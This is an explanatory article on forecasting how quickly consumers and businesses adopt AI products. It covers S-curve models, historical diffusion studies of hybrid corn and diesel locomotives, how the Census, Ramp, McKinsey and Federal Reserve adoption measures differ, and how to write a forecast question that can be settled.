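# Forecasting how fast AI products are adopted by consumers and by businesses

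## What an adoption forecast is and why consumers and businesses are forecast separately

An adoption forecast is an estimate of how many people or organisations will be using a product, or paying for it, by a stated date. For AI products it makes sense to forecast consumers and businesses separately, because they start using a product in different ways. A person can open a chatbot in a web browser and start typing within a minute, while a company may need a budget, a security review and a signed contract before its staff can use the same model.

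Businesses are not necessarily slower than consumers to adopt a product, though many people conclude that they are. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the standard textbook on how new things spread, sorts adoption decisions by who makes them. An individual makes an optional decision alone, the members of a group make a collective decision by consensus, and a few people with power or expertise make an authority decision for everyone. Consumers mostly make optional decisions, while organisations lean towards collective and authority ones. Rogers gives the example of a company that installs e-mail, where an individual employee may have little or no say. Optional decisions are usually faster than collective ones, but authority decisions are generally the fastest. A chief executive who orders a chatbot for 50,000 staff can add as many users in a day as word of mouth would add in months.

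Rogers cautioned that staff may quietly work around a company's order to use a product. A business forecast therefore often has to cover two decisions, the company's to adopt the product and then the employee's to use it, and a good forecast of one can be a poor forecast of the other.

Product planners use adoption forecasts to estimate when demand will peak and how high it will be. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of growth models, mentions capacity planning and inventory management as applications. Planners who underestimate demand keep customers waiting, or end up with idle machines if they overestimate it. Investors also depend on these forecasts because they pay today for growth that they expect years from now, so a small error in the assumed growth rate compounds into a large error in price.

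Labour economists need to know which firms adopted AI, and when, to measure its effect on jobs. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) joined payment records from Ramp, a US financial technology company, to workforce records for more than 21,000 US firms, and found that firms that adopt AI grow employment by 10%. A firm whose staff all use free accounts would look like a non-adopter in such data, making the comparison less accurate. Where and when adoption happens also matters to policymakers. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that Singapore used the chatbot Claude about 4.6 times as much as expected for its working-age population, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much. If productivity gains follow use, a government that misjudges the timing of adoption will prepare for them too early or too late.

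### The terms

Adoption means that a person or organisation starts using or paying for a product, by a stated test and within a stated period. Rogers defined it more strictly, as a decision to make full use of the innovation, so a company running a trial with fifty licences would not count as an adopter. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. A segment is a group of potential adopters that gets its own forecast, such as consumers, large firms or small firms.

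The stated test does a lot of work. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, set two figures for businesses side by side. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. In Ramp's index, which counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product, the figure for September 2026 was 55.9%. Among consumers, payment is rare: PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) put the share of US consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at 4.5%. So on a test of payment, businesses are far ahead of consumers. (It's an easier test for a business, though. A firm with a thousand employees passes it with a single subscription.)

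A consumer product is one that an individual chooses and uses for themselves, free or paid. A business product is one that an organisation chooses or pays for. The same model can be both, depending on who chose it. An accountant who personally pays for a chatbot and uses it on client work has adopted a consumer product, whether or not the employer approves.

The ceiling is the highest level of adoption that a forecaster assumes a growth curve will approach, and it is rarely 100%. Depth of use is how much an adopter uses the product after adopting it, measured by the share of staff using it, frequency, tasks or spending. Businesses that count equally as adopters can differ greatly in depth. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reported that the top 1% of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026, more than 600 times what the typical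 company spent (around $12 or less).

It also matters whether the forecast is about AI as a whole, a particular product, or a feature inside a product people already have. The three are easy to confuse.

AI use as a whole can grow while a leading product loses market share. Appel and colleagues cite a survey in which 40% of US employees reported using AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. Yet Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT's share had fallen below half by June 2026, even though it still had over a billion monthly users. A user who switches chatbots changes the forecasts for both products but not the forecast for AI as a whole.

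A feature added to an existing product already has an audience, so its early growth looks quite different from a new product's. Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025. Appel and colleagues found that searches of databases and other electronic sources rose sixteenfold between early 2025 and August, but only from 0.03% to 0.49% of sampled conversations. People who have a feature also don't necessarily use it. The investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, in *Why Consumer AI Appears to be Lagging Enterprise*, recounts a test by the travel publication Skift in which ChatGPT repeatedly failed to use connected booking apps until the tester pushed back. A feature can have at most as many users as the product has, and it may have far fewer if it works badly.

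### The S-curve

Plot the cumulative share of adopters against time and the result is usually S-shaped: slow, then steep, then slow again. The simplest equation with that shape is the logistic:

F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

F(t) is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling on that share. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, so changing t0 shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The steepness is r, and with a larger r the same rise takes fewer years.

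The curve has this shape because its growth rate is rF(1 − F/K). Growth depends on how many people have already adopted (F) and on the fraction of eventual adopters who haven't yet (1 − F/K). At the start that fraction is close to 1, so growth is roughly proportional to F and adoption rises almost exponentially. Later the fraction shrinks, and growth slows toward zero.

The table compares exponential growth with two logistic curves that start from the same point, with r equal to 1 and time measured in years. One logistic curve has a ceiling of 80% of the population and a midpoint at 5 years, and the other has a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint at about 4.3 years.

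| Year | Logistic, ceiling 80% | Logistic, ceiling 40% | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 17.0% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 79.5% |
| 6 | 58.5% | 33.8% | 216% |

For the first two years, the values in the columns are too close for any survey to distinguish. By year 6, one product has reached most of the population, another has reached a third of it, and the exponential forecast exceeds the whole population. Forecasters can therefore estimate the growth rate, r, fairly well from early data, but can learn almost nothing about the ceiling on adoption, K.

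A forecaster can err by projecting early growth past the ceiling on adoption or by mistaking a pause for that ceiling. Rogers describes a study by the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross of how 259 Iowa farmers adopted hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed. Adoption quadrupled from 10% in 1933 to 40% in 1936, and projecting another quadrupling would have put it at 160% by 1939. For AI, *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported in June 2025 that adoption in Ramp's data appeared to be flattening after ten months of increases. By September 2026, more than half of the businesses in that data were paying for AI, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

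On a logistic curve, the natural log of the ratio of adopters to remaining potential adopters rises by exactly r every year. This yearly change, called the logit slope, is useful for comparing products at different stages of adoption. Percentage growth falls throughout the same curve, so it makes a newer product seem to spread faster than an older one even when both follow identical paths.

### Corn, locomotives and kinds of adopters

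Economists' habit of using logistic curves to describe adoption comes from a study of corn. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted a separate curve to each US state and crop-reporting district, reducing the data for each place to an origin, a slope and a ceiling. Griliches attributed the differences between places mostly to profit.

Griliches (1960) reports in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. The South started late largely because of supply, not because its farmers were conservative. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and they went first to the places where they could sell the most seed. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

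Once hybrid seed was on sale, the slope of the adoption curve depended on how much farmers gained by switching. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than the old varieties nearly everywhere, which meant more extra bushels on good land, so farmers there switched faster. On Griliches's scale, a slope of 1.00 meant that adoption took four years to go from 12% to 88% of acreage, and a slope of 0.5 meant that it took eight. Profit also affected the ceiling, the level at which adoption stopped rising. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100%, but the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%. Griliches warned that a ceiling can move when the product or the market improves, which is relevant to AI models.

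Looking back on this work, Griliches noted that it treated time as essentially exogenous. Adoption rises in the equation as time passes, but the causes have to come from outside it. He also disagreed with the sociologists about what those causes were. He granted that education and social standing might determine which farmers adopted first, but he thought these differences mostly cancelled out across whole regions, where economic factors mattered most. He admitted that his data could not fully separate economic from social causes, since poor corn land and poor farmers tended to occur together.

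The business side of the subject begins with the economist Edwin Mansfield's studies of large companies. *Technical change and the rate of imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) covers how a technique spreads from one firm to the next, and *Intrafirm rates of diffusion of an innovation* (Mansfield, 1963) covers how it spreads inside a firm that has already started using it. *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield, 1965) summarises both. It took about fifteen years for all the major US railroads to begin using diesel locomotives, and about thirty for car retarders, the trackside brakes in freight yards. A technique spread faster when it was more profitable and when it required a smaller investment relative to the firm's size.

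Once railroads had started using diesels, they still took years to switch over. Among thirty railroads that Mansfield picked at random, going from 10% to 90% diesel took another nine years on average. Six took three or four years, and three took fourteen or more. On a logistic curve, nine years corresponds to a slope of about 0.5. A count of railroads that owned diesels would not have shown how long the switch took, just as a count of companies that pay for AI does not show the gap between spending $12 and $7,400 per employee.

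Individuals also increase their use gradually. The average Iowa farmer tried hybrid seed on a small plot, often about an acre, and took three or four years to plant the whole farm with it. Farmers typically first heard about the seed from a salesman, but neighbours did more to persuade them. The Bass model later included both kinds of influence, outside influence and imitation, as separate terms in one equation.

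Rogers is best known for dividing adopters into groups by how early they adopt. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation* gives the usual shares: innovators (2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). These categories are hard to use for forecasting because they depend on when people adopted relative to everyone else. Product teams that say they have "reached the early majority" can't be confident of it until diffusion is well along. The shares also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who never adopt, so the scheme can't forecast how many people will eventually adopt.

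### Chatbots first, then company spending

Any method of forecasting AI adoption should be able to account for why business spending on AI surged later than its use. Consumers took up ChatGPT at a speed with few precedents after OpenAI released it in late 2022, and by December 2025 OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) counted more than 800 million weekly users. The share of businesses paying for AI also jumped after ChatGPT's launch and has climbed steadily since, according to FRED Blog. The surge in spending came later. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimated that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times the entire market a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which sells to those businesses, so the figure deserves some caution, but half that growth would still be a large increase.

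By 2026 some observers were asking why consumers, rather than businesses, were slow to adopt AI. MBI Deep Dives argues that the difference depends on who is responsible for fixing failures. When an AI tool breaks inside a company, it is somebody's job to fix it, whereas a consumer whose travel agent bot fails just goes back to Google. This is an investor's opinion based on one travel-booking test. It fits the pattern of consumers who chat with AI a great deal and delegate little to it, but so would the simpler explanation that companies have more work worth paying to automate.

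The surge may already be easing. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by businesses on Ramp reached a new peak in October 2026 but rose only 1.65% from September, and that assumptions of rapid growth were starting to break down. A rise of 1.65% a month compounds to about 22% a year, whereas quadrupling in a year takes about 12% a month. Both rates could be accurate, because Menlo was estimating a whole market and Ramp's data cover only its own customers. One slow month is also weak evidence that spending is nearing a limit, as the June 2025 pause showed.

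## Choose what to count and which source will settle the forecast

At the end of 2025, 18% of US businesses were using AI according to the Census Bureau, and 47% were paying for it according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census and Atlanta surveys.

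The three organisations count different firms, define adoption differently and look back over different periods. Suppose somebody forecast that December that business adoption would "pass 50% during 2026". Adoption had already passed 50% on the Atlanta Fed's measure, passed it during 2026 on Ramp's, and is still far below it on the Census Bureau's.

### The main business measures

Most of the commonly quoted figures for business adoption come from a handful of sources. The Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, and Kent Applied, a healthcare consultancy, tabulates the results on its page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Ramp compiles its monthly AI Index from its customers' payments. McKinsey surveys people at organisations around the world. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives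 in four countries, with the Atlanta Fed as their US partner. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares it with the Census survey.

| Measure | Population | Test of adoption | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US employer businesses, each counted once | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) |
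| Ramp AI Index | More than 85,000 US businesses that use Ramp | Paid for an AI product or service that month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly nine in ten (May to June 2026) |
| *Firm Data on AI* | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Firm currently uses AI | 69% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
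| Eurostat | Firms with ten or more employees in 32 European countries | Uses any of eight listed AI technologies | Roughly 20% in the EU (around early 2025) |

The Eurostat figure is an inference. The St. Louis Fed economists put the share of EU firms using AI to produce goods or services at about 4% and found that the share using it for any purpose was on average five times larger.

The Census Bureau's survey counts every business equally, so a three-person plumbing firm has the same weight as a bank. The questionnaire goes to about 200,000 businesses at a time, gets around 20,000 replies each time, and covers a sample of 1.2 million in twelve weeks.

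Ramp measures AI adoption from its customers' card, invoice and bank-transfer records rather than from a survey. It identifies AI purchases by merchant names and the line items on receipts. This misses free tools, employees' personal accounts, and AI bundled with other software. Ramp thinks it undercounts Google's Gemini because many firms get it with their office software. But Ramp also counts paid subscriptions that nobody uses.

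The FRED Blog summarized Ramp's data as showing that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. This is wrong as written because the series, "Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Ramp Businesses", covers only Ramp's customers, who aren't a random sample of US firms. In September, 79.9% of Ramp's customers in the information sector and 49.9% of those in retail paid for AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use that spring at 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail.

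Ramp's adoption figures are two to three and a half times higher than the Census Bureau's, even though Ramp doesn't count firms with only free accounts as adopters. A few months of growth can't explain the gap. Ramp's customers are probably unusually keen on AI, and many businesses that use AI probably tell the Census Bureau that they don't. The accurate description of Ramp's result is "more than half of the US businesses that use Ramp".

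The mix of Ramp's customers also changes. In an early account of the index, Ramp described a sample of just over 30,000 businesses. The sample has nearly tripled since then, so part of any rise in the index could come from new customers who differ from the old ones.

McKinsey's figure leans towards big companies. Benaich notes that 36% of its respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and that McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP. Brookings cites a 2025 comparison in which McKinsey's figure was already far higher than the Census Bureau's, at 72% against about 9%.

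The period over which a source counts payments can greatly affect its adoption figures. In its research on small businesses, JPMorganChase calls a firm an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, and a user only in the periods when it pays. The number of adopters cannot fall when firms cancel, so the number of users is more useful for forecasting revenue.

### Why the figures are so far apart

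Weighting by employment means counting each firm in proportion to its staff, so the result is the share of workers whose employer uses AI. This weighting raises the adoption rate because large firms use AI more. According to figures Allen cites, US businesses with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of firms but have 56% of the employees. Businesses with fewer than 50 are 95% of firms and have 27% of the employees.

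Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six Census surveys up to early October 2026 for each size of firm. AI use was 40.7% among businesses with 250 or more employees, 33.5% among those with 100 to 249, 27.9% among those with 50 to 99, and between 21% and 24% in every smaller size class. Weighting these rates by number of firms gives an overall rate of about 23%, while weighting them by number of employees gives about 34%.

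So weighting adds around eleven points, which is a lot but far less than the gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures. Allen thought the surveys disagree mainly because they likely differ in sampling and in the unit counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, makes this hard to accept. It covers the same winter as the Atlanta survey and puts the employment-weighted share at 32%, against Atlanta's 78%. Even Atlanta's unweighted figure was 69%, more than double the Census Bureau's rate among the largest firms.

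The form of the question probably explains more. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including text generation, machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and using any one of them counted as using AI. The Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. An executive who wouldn't think of a warehouse robot as "AI" may still tick it on a list. When Allen counts only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the Atlanta figure drops from 78% to 54%.

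St. Louis Fed economists used European data to estimate how many US firms use AI for any purpose. They multiplied the share of US firms using AI in production in early 2025, which was 7%, by the European ratio of AI use for any purpose to AI use in production, and got 34%. When the Census Bureau broadened its question that November, it found 17%. The economists suspect that much of the remaining difference comes from Eurostat's use of a list, and note that the Census Bureau also gets higher rates when it asks about specific technologies or functions.

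The Census figures also seem too low compared with what workers report. About 41% of the workforce said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of individuals by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The share of workers whose firm has at least one AI user must be higher than 41%, unless everyone at those firms uses it. Yet in the Census working paper, only 41% of employment was at firms where workers used AI in their tasks, and only 32% was at firms that used it in a business function. The Atlanta Fed's figure of 54% for language models is much more consistent with the workers' answers.

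Some workers may be using AI without telling their employer, so a manager could honestly tell the Census Bureau that the firm doesn't use it. Allen doubts that this is still a major cause of the gap, given how many executives report AI use. Executives may also be exaggerating, since they are now under pressure to show that they use AI to become more efficient. Nobody has measured how much this adds to the gap.

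A forecaster can use a figure that is too low if it is too low by the same amount each time. The Census Bureau has changed the question in its series twice, so the error may not have stayed the same.

### Three wordings in one Census series

In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025. Allen calculates that the share grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, an increase of only 3.9 percentage points.

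The question's earlier wording confused some respondents in the Census Bureau's test interviews, which Ramp quotes. Some thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped to between 17% and 18%.

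Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had argued for nearly a year that the official figures were too low, and he welcomed the change. A Census economist who worked on the survey told him that they had opposed it because it meant losing the ability to track growth from 2023. The new question is better, but forecasters can't join the two halves of the series. A single conversion factor won't work because the jump varied so much by industry. Allen found that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

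A series like this is easy to misread. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It showed the rate for businesses with 250 or more employees falling from about 14% in July to about 12% in August. Firms of that size send in only about 2% of the replies, or some 440 per survey. With so few replies, sampling error alone can move a single result by about three points in either direction and an average of six surveys by a little over one, so the drop was on the edge of what chance could produce.

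The old wording made the chart weaker still as evidence about AI in large companies. A bank that had given chatbots to its marketing and personnel departments could truthfully have answered no. On the broader question, Willison found, the rate for the same class of firms was around 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% by early October. (Someone who had bet in September 2025 that the line would be back above 14% by February would have won easily, mostly because of the new wording.)

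The third wording first appeared in the survey sent out on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order by President Trump, the Census Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", which it notes was formerly called artificial intelligence. The same functions count, but the examples are new and include "virtual SI agents for customer service".

So far the change seems to have had little effect on the headline rate. Kent Applied's table shows 24.6% in the last survey under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The rate had been rising by about 0.3 points per survey, and the new figures are within a point of that trend. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% of businesses now answer "do not know", compared with 10 to 11% in Allen's data for late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused this increase,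 and two or three surveys are too few to tell. The "do not know" share is worth tracking because a business that switches from "yes" to "do not know" lowers the measured rate even if its use of AI hasn't changed.

The Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and their answers have been fairly good forecasts. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using it, and the actual rate matched that by the end of June. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% expected to be using it, and the actual rate in July was slightly lower. The expected share ranged from 20% to 23% between December 2025 and May 2026, and use had reached 25% by 1 November, so if anything, businesses have lately underestimated their future use.

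### Counting consumers

No government survey tracks consumer use of AI every two weeks, so forecasters have to choose between companies' own counts, population surveys, and estimates of app and web traffic, each with a different weakness.

A company's own count, such as OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users, is usually the only direct measure of a particular product. But accounts are easier to count than people. Someone with separate personal and work accounts may be counted twice, while a couple who share a login are counted once. These totals also mix personal use with work that people do on personal accounts. Companies also choose when to publish, and Microsoft has stopped updating its Copilot user numbers.

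Adding up the counts for several products makes the double counting worse. In September 2026, 43.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, a total of 84.4%. Only 55.9% paid any AI company, so at least 28.5% paid both, which is more than half of the firms that paid for AI. Consumers can switch between free chatbots at no cost, so there is little reason to expect less overlap among them.

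Traffic panels fill some of the gaps. Analytics companies such as Similarweb and Sensor Tower estimate visits and downloads from a sample of devices. Their estimates come out often and cover rival products in the same way, which makes them useful for measuring market share. They are less useful for measuring adoption, because one person's phone and laptop can be counted as two users and because a panel of websites doesn't capture the use of a chatbot inside another company's app.

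Population surveys count people, which is what a forecast of consumer adoption usually needs. The Real-Time Population Survey is the most convenient because it separates work use from personal use and repeats its questions every quarter, with 5,000 to 6,000 responses each time. In November 2025, about 50% of the population used generative AI outside work, up 10.4 points in a year. Use at work rose almost as much, by 9.7 points, to 41% of the workforce. Adding the two percentages would count many people twice.

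Adoption figures vary widely depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted as a user. In the same survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs at all, 35.2% had used it in the previous week, and only 12% used it daily. A headline about "AI users" could refer to any of these groups.

The list effect also appears among individuals. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of US workers had used AI on the job for at least one of eleven tasks in March 2026. That is 14 points above the Real-Time Population Survey's figure from four months earlier, and growth at the rate that survey found would account for only three or four of those points.

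Headlines also sometimes use a different unit from the survey they cite. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reported that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, based on a Census household survey from June 2025. Respondents had reported whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. If two adults live together and each independently has a 35% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one of them does is 58%. If both always make the same choice, the household and individual rates are equal. So the share of adults using AI could have been anywhere from about a third to more than half.

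Two other surveys could settle a forecast if the pollster asks the same question again. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 5,119 US adults in February 2026 through its standing panel. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers both professional and personal use, with rounds in April, August and November 2025.

### Writing the question

A forecast question is well posed if two people who disagree about AI would later agree on whether the forecast came true. The question needs six parts.

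1. Population. Say which people or firms the forecast covers, and whether each firm counts once or in proportion to its staff.
2. Event. Give the test of adoption and the period it covers, such as "used in the past two weeks" or "paid during the month". Copy the wording from the source where possible.
3. Threshold. Pick a number that you are honestly unsure about, and keep it clear of the noise. The national Census figure fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 and took a month to recover, so a question that turns on one survey is partly a bet on sampling error. Averaging six surveys is better, because six cover the Bureau's whole rotating sample.
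4. Date. Give the period that the data must describe and a separate deadline for publication. The Census Bureau's article on large firms gives national use as 19.8% for the period ending 3 May 2026, while Kent Applied has 19.5% for that date and 19.8% for 19 April. The likely reason is that the Bureau went by when it collected the answers and Kent Applied by the two weeks that the answers describe.
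5. Resolution source. Name the exact series, and say whether the first published figure or the latest revision counts. TechInformed reported that 56% of businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in July 2026, but Ramp's later table puts August at 55.2%. Either adoption fell or Ramp revised its history, and a close forecast could depend on which. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, list public indicators of firm adoption that are good candidates.
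6. Fallback. Decide in advance what happens if the source changes its question, misses a release or closes. A new name for the same thing should leave the forecast standing. A change in what counts as use should cancel it, because the answer would otherwise depend on the questionnaire.

The following question for the business segment follows these rules. Will the share of US employer businesses that report using AI, under whatever name, in any business function average at least 30.0% across the six Census surveys that cover the two-week periods ending between 18 April and 27 June 2027? The national figures on the Census Bureau's website on 31 July 2027 will settle the answer. If the Bureau publishes only four or five of these surveys, the answer will be based on their average. If it publishes fewer, or changes which uses count, the question is void.

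The six surveys up to 1 November 2026 averaged 24.1%. If the average keeps rising at the past year's pace, it will reach a little over 29%, which is close enough to the threshold that the outcome is uncertain.

The Real-Time Population Survey can also settle a forecast about consumers. Will at least 65% of the population it covers use generative AI outside work in the first survey round held on or after 1 May 2027, according to the Generative AI Adoption Tracker, the website where the economists publish their results, on 30 September 2027? If there has been no such round by then, the latest earlier round from 2027 is used, and if there is none the question is void. Using Pew as the fallback would be a mistake, because a different survey would probably give a different level even if nobody's behaviour had changed. If use grows by 10.4 points a year from November 2025, it will reach about 66%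 in May 2027, but a forecaster should check the rounds since November 2025 before choosing the threshold.

Both of these questions are about AI as a whole. For a single vendor's business customers, the natural source is Ramp's series. Kharazian reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. A question based on this series covers only Ramp's customers, and its fallback has to account for differences in company names, since Ramp's September table lists xAI where Kharazian's October commentary has SpaceXAI. For a single consumer product, the resolution source may have to be the company's own announcement. The accurate wording is then "Will the company announce at least this many weekly users by this date?", and the forecaster has to estimate both the number of users and the chance that the company announces nothing.

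## Compare growth rates on the same footing

Since 2023, AI adoption by US businesses has sped up, slowed down or held steady, depending on how growth is measured. In Tabarrok's figures for the first wording of the Census Bureau's question, the share of firms using AI rose by about 3 percentage points a year. Under the second wording, it rose by 8.3 points a year. But percentage growth fell between the two periods, from about 60% a year to 49%, and the logit slope was about 0.5 in both.

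All of these calculations are correct, though comparing them across the change of wording assumes that the narrower and broader kinds of use spread in the same way. Anyone asking whether consumers or businesses are adopting faster has to choose a measure, ideally before seeing which side it favours.

### Six measures of speed

The table follows one imaginary product up a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a logit slope of 0.5.

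| Adoption now | Points gained in the next year | Percentage growth in the next year | Years until adoption doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 64% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 55% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 12.2 | 24% | Never |
| 90% | 3.7 | 4% | Never |

Percentage points per year are the most useful measure for planning capacity, since they show how many new users to prepare for. But they are a poor measure of how easily a product spreads, because they peak at the midpoint of the adoption curve. This product gains about twenty times as many points a year at 50% adoption as at 1%.

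Percentage growth is (later ÷ earlier)^(1/years) − 1. It is inflated for new products because it divides by the number of existing adopters, which is small at first. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced in February that weekly users of Codex, its coding tool, had more than tripled since the start of the year to 1.6 million. At that pace Codex would have passed 30 million by mid-August, but *OpenAI*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts OpenAI's coding and work products combined at 20 million by then. Percentage growth is misleadingly low near the ceiling. In the last row of the table, adoption grows by only 4%, even though more than a third of the holdouts adopt within the year.

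Doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, where g is the yearly change in the natural log of the number of adopters. It's easy to confuse g with the annual percentage growth rate. For US firms, growth of 49% a year means a g of 0.40 and a doubling time of 1.7 years, but using 0.49 in the formula gives 1.4. Doubling times can also imply impossible levels of future adoption. If 24.6% of firms have adopted, that share can double at most twice more.

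The logit slope corrects for both the small base and the ceiling, provided that adoption really follows a logistic curve:

slope = [ln(F2 / (K − F2)) − ln(F1 / (K − F1))] / (t2 − t1)

F1 and F2 are adoption at times t1 and t2, and K is the ceiling, which the forecaster has to assume. While adoption is far below any plausible ceiling, the choice of K hardly matters. Take the chatbot Claude, whose mobile app went from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, by an estimate in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT added about twice as many users in that year but grew by only 43%. With a ceiling of 5 billion for each, Claude's slope is 2.9 and ChatGPT's about 0.4, so Claude's small base doesn't explain away its lead. (Some of those new app users may have used Claude on the web before, which would make its growth look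 faster than it was.)

Companies like to advertise how many years after launch a product reached a threshold, such as a billion users. This measure uses a single point on the adoption curve and depends heavily on what counts as the launch.

The lag between two adoption curves is how much later one segment reaches a given level than the other. Measuring it requires the same unit for both segments, but no estimate of the ceiling. By Willison's averages, 33.5% of businesses with 100 to 249 employees used AI in early October 2026. The largest businesses had passed that level in about April, so the medium-sized ones were roughly half a year behind.

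The gap in percentage points is much less informative than the lag. Suppose two segments follow identical curves with a slope of 0.5, one year apart. When the leader is at 10%, the gap is under four points. When the leader is at 50%, the gap is twelve points, though the follower is still one year behind.

The lag between firms' plans to use AI and their actual use can also change. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that it was about six months in 2025, but it had been longer before. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's summary of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. At that rate, the growth they expected in six months would have taken about ten months.

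### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI gives ChatGPT user numbers at product events and in funding announcements, so the series is irregular and the figures are rounded. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) records 100 million for 2023 and more than 800 million for October 2025. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* gives about 200 million for August 2024, and Willison (2025) quotes ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, for the figures of 500 million and 700 million. OpenAI announced 900 million in February 2026. The News in Data dates the first billion to August 2026, and the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for 29 September.

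| Date | Weekly users | Added per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 10 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | 42 million |
| 4 August 2025 | 700 million | 48 million |
| 6 October 2025 | 800 million | 48 million |
| 27 February 2026 | 900 million | 21 million |
| Early to mid-August 2026 | 1 billion | 18 million |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Over 100 million |

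eWeek described the rise from 200 to 900 million as a 350% increase in a year and a half, which works out to a doubling every eight months. But most of that growth came early. Between October 2025 and February 2026 the number of users was growing at 35% a year, a doubling time of 2.3 years. Somebody who projected the eighteen-month rate forward from February would have forecast 1.8 billion users for the start of November. The recent rate would have given 1.1 billion, much closer to the actual 1.2 billion.

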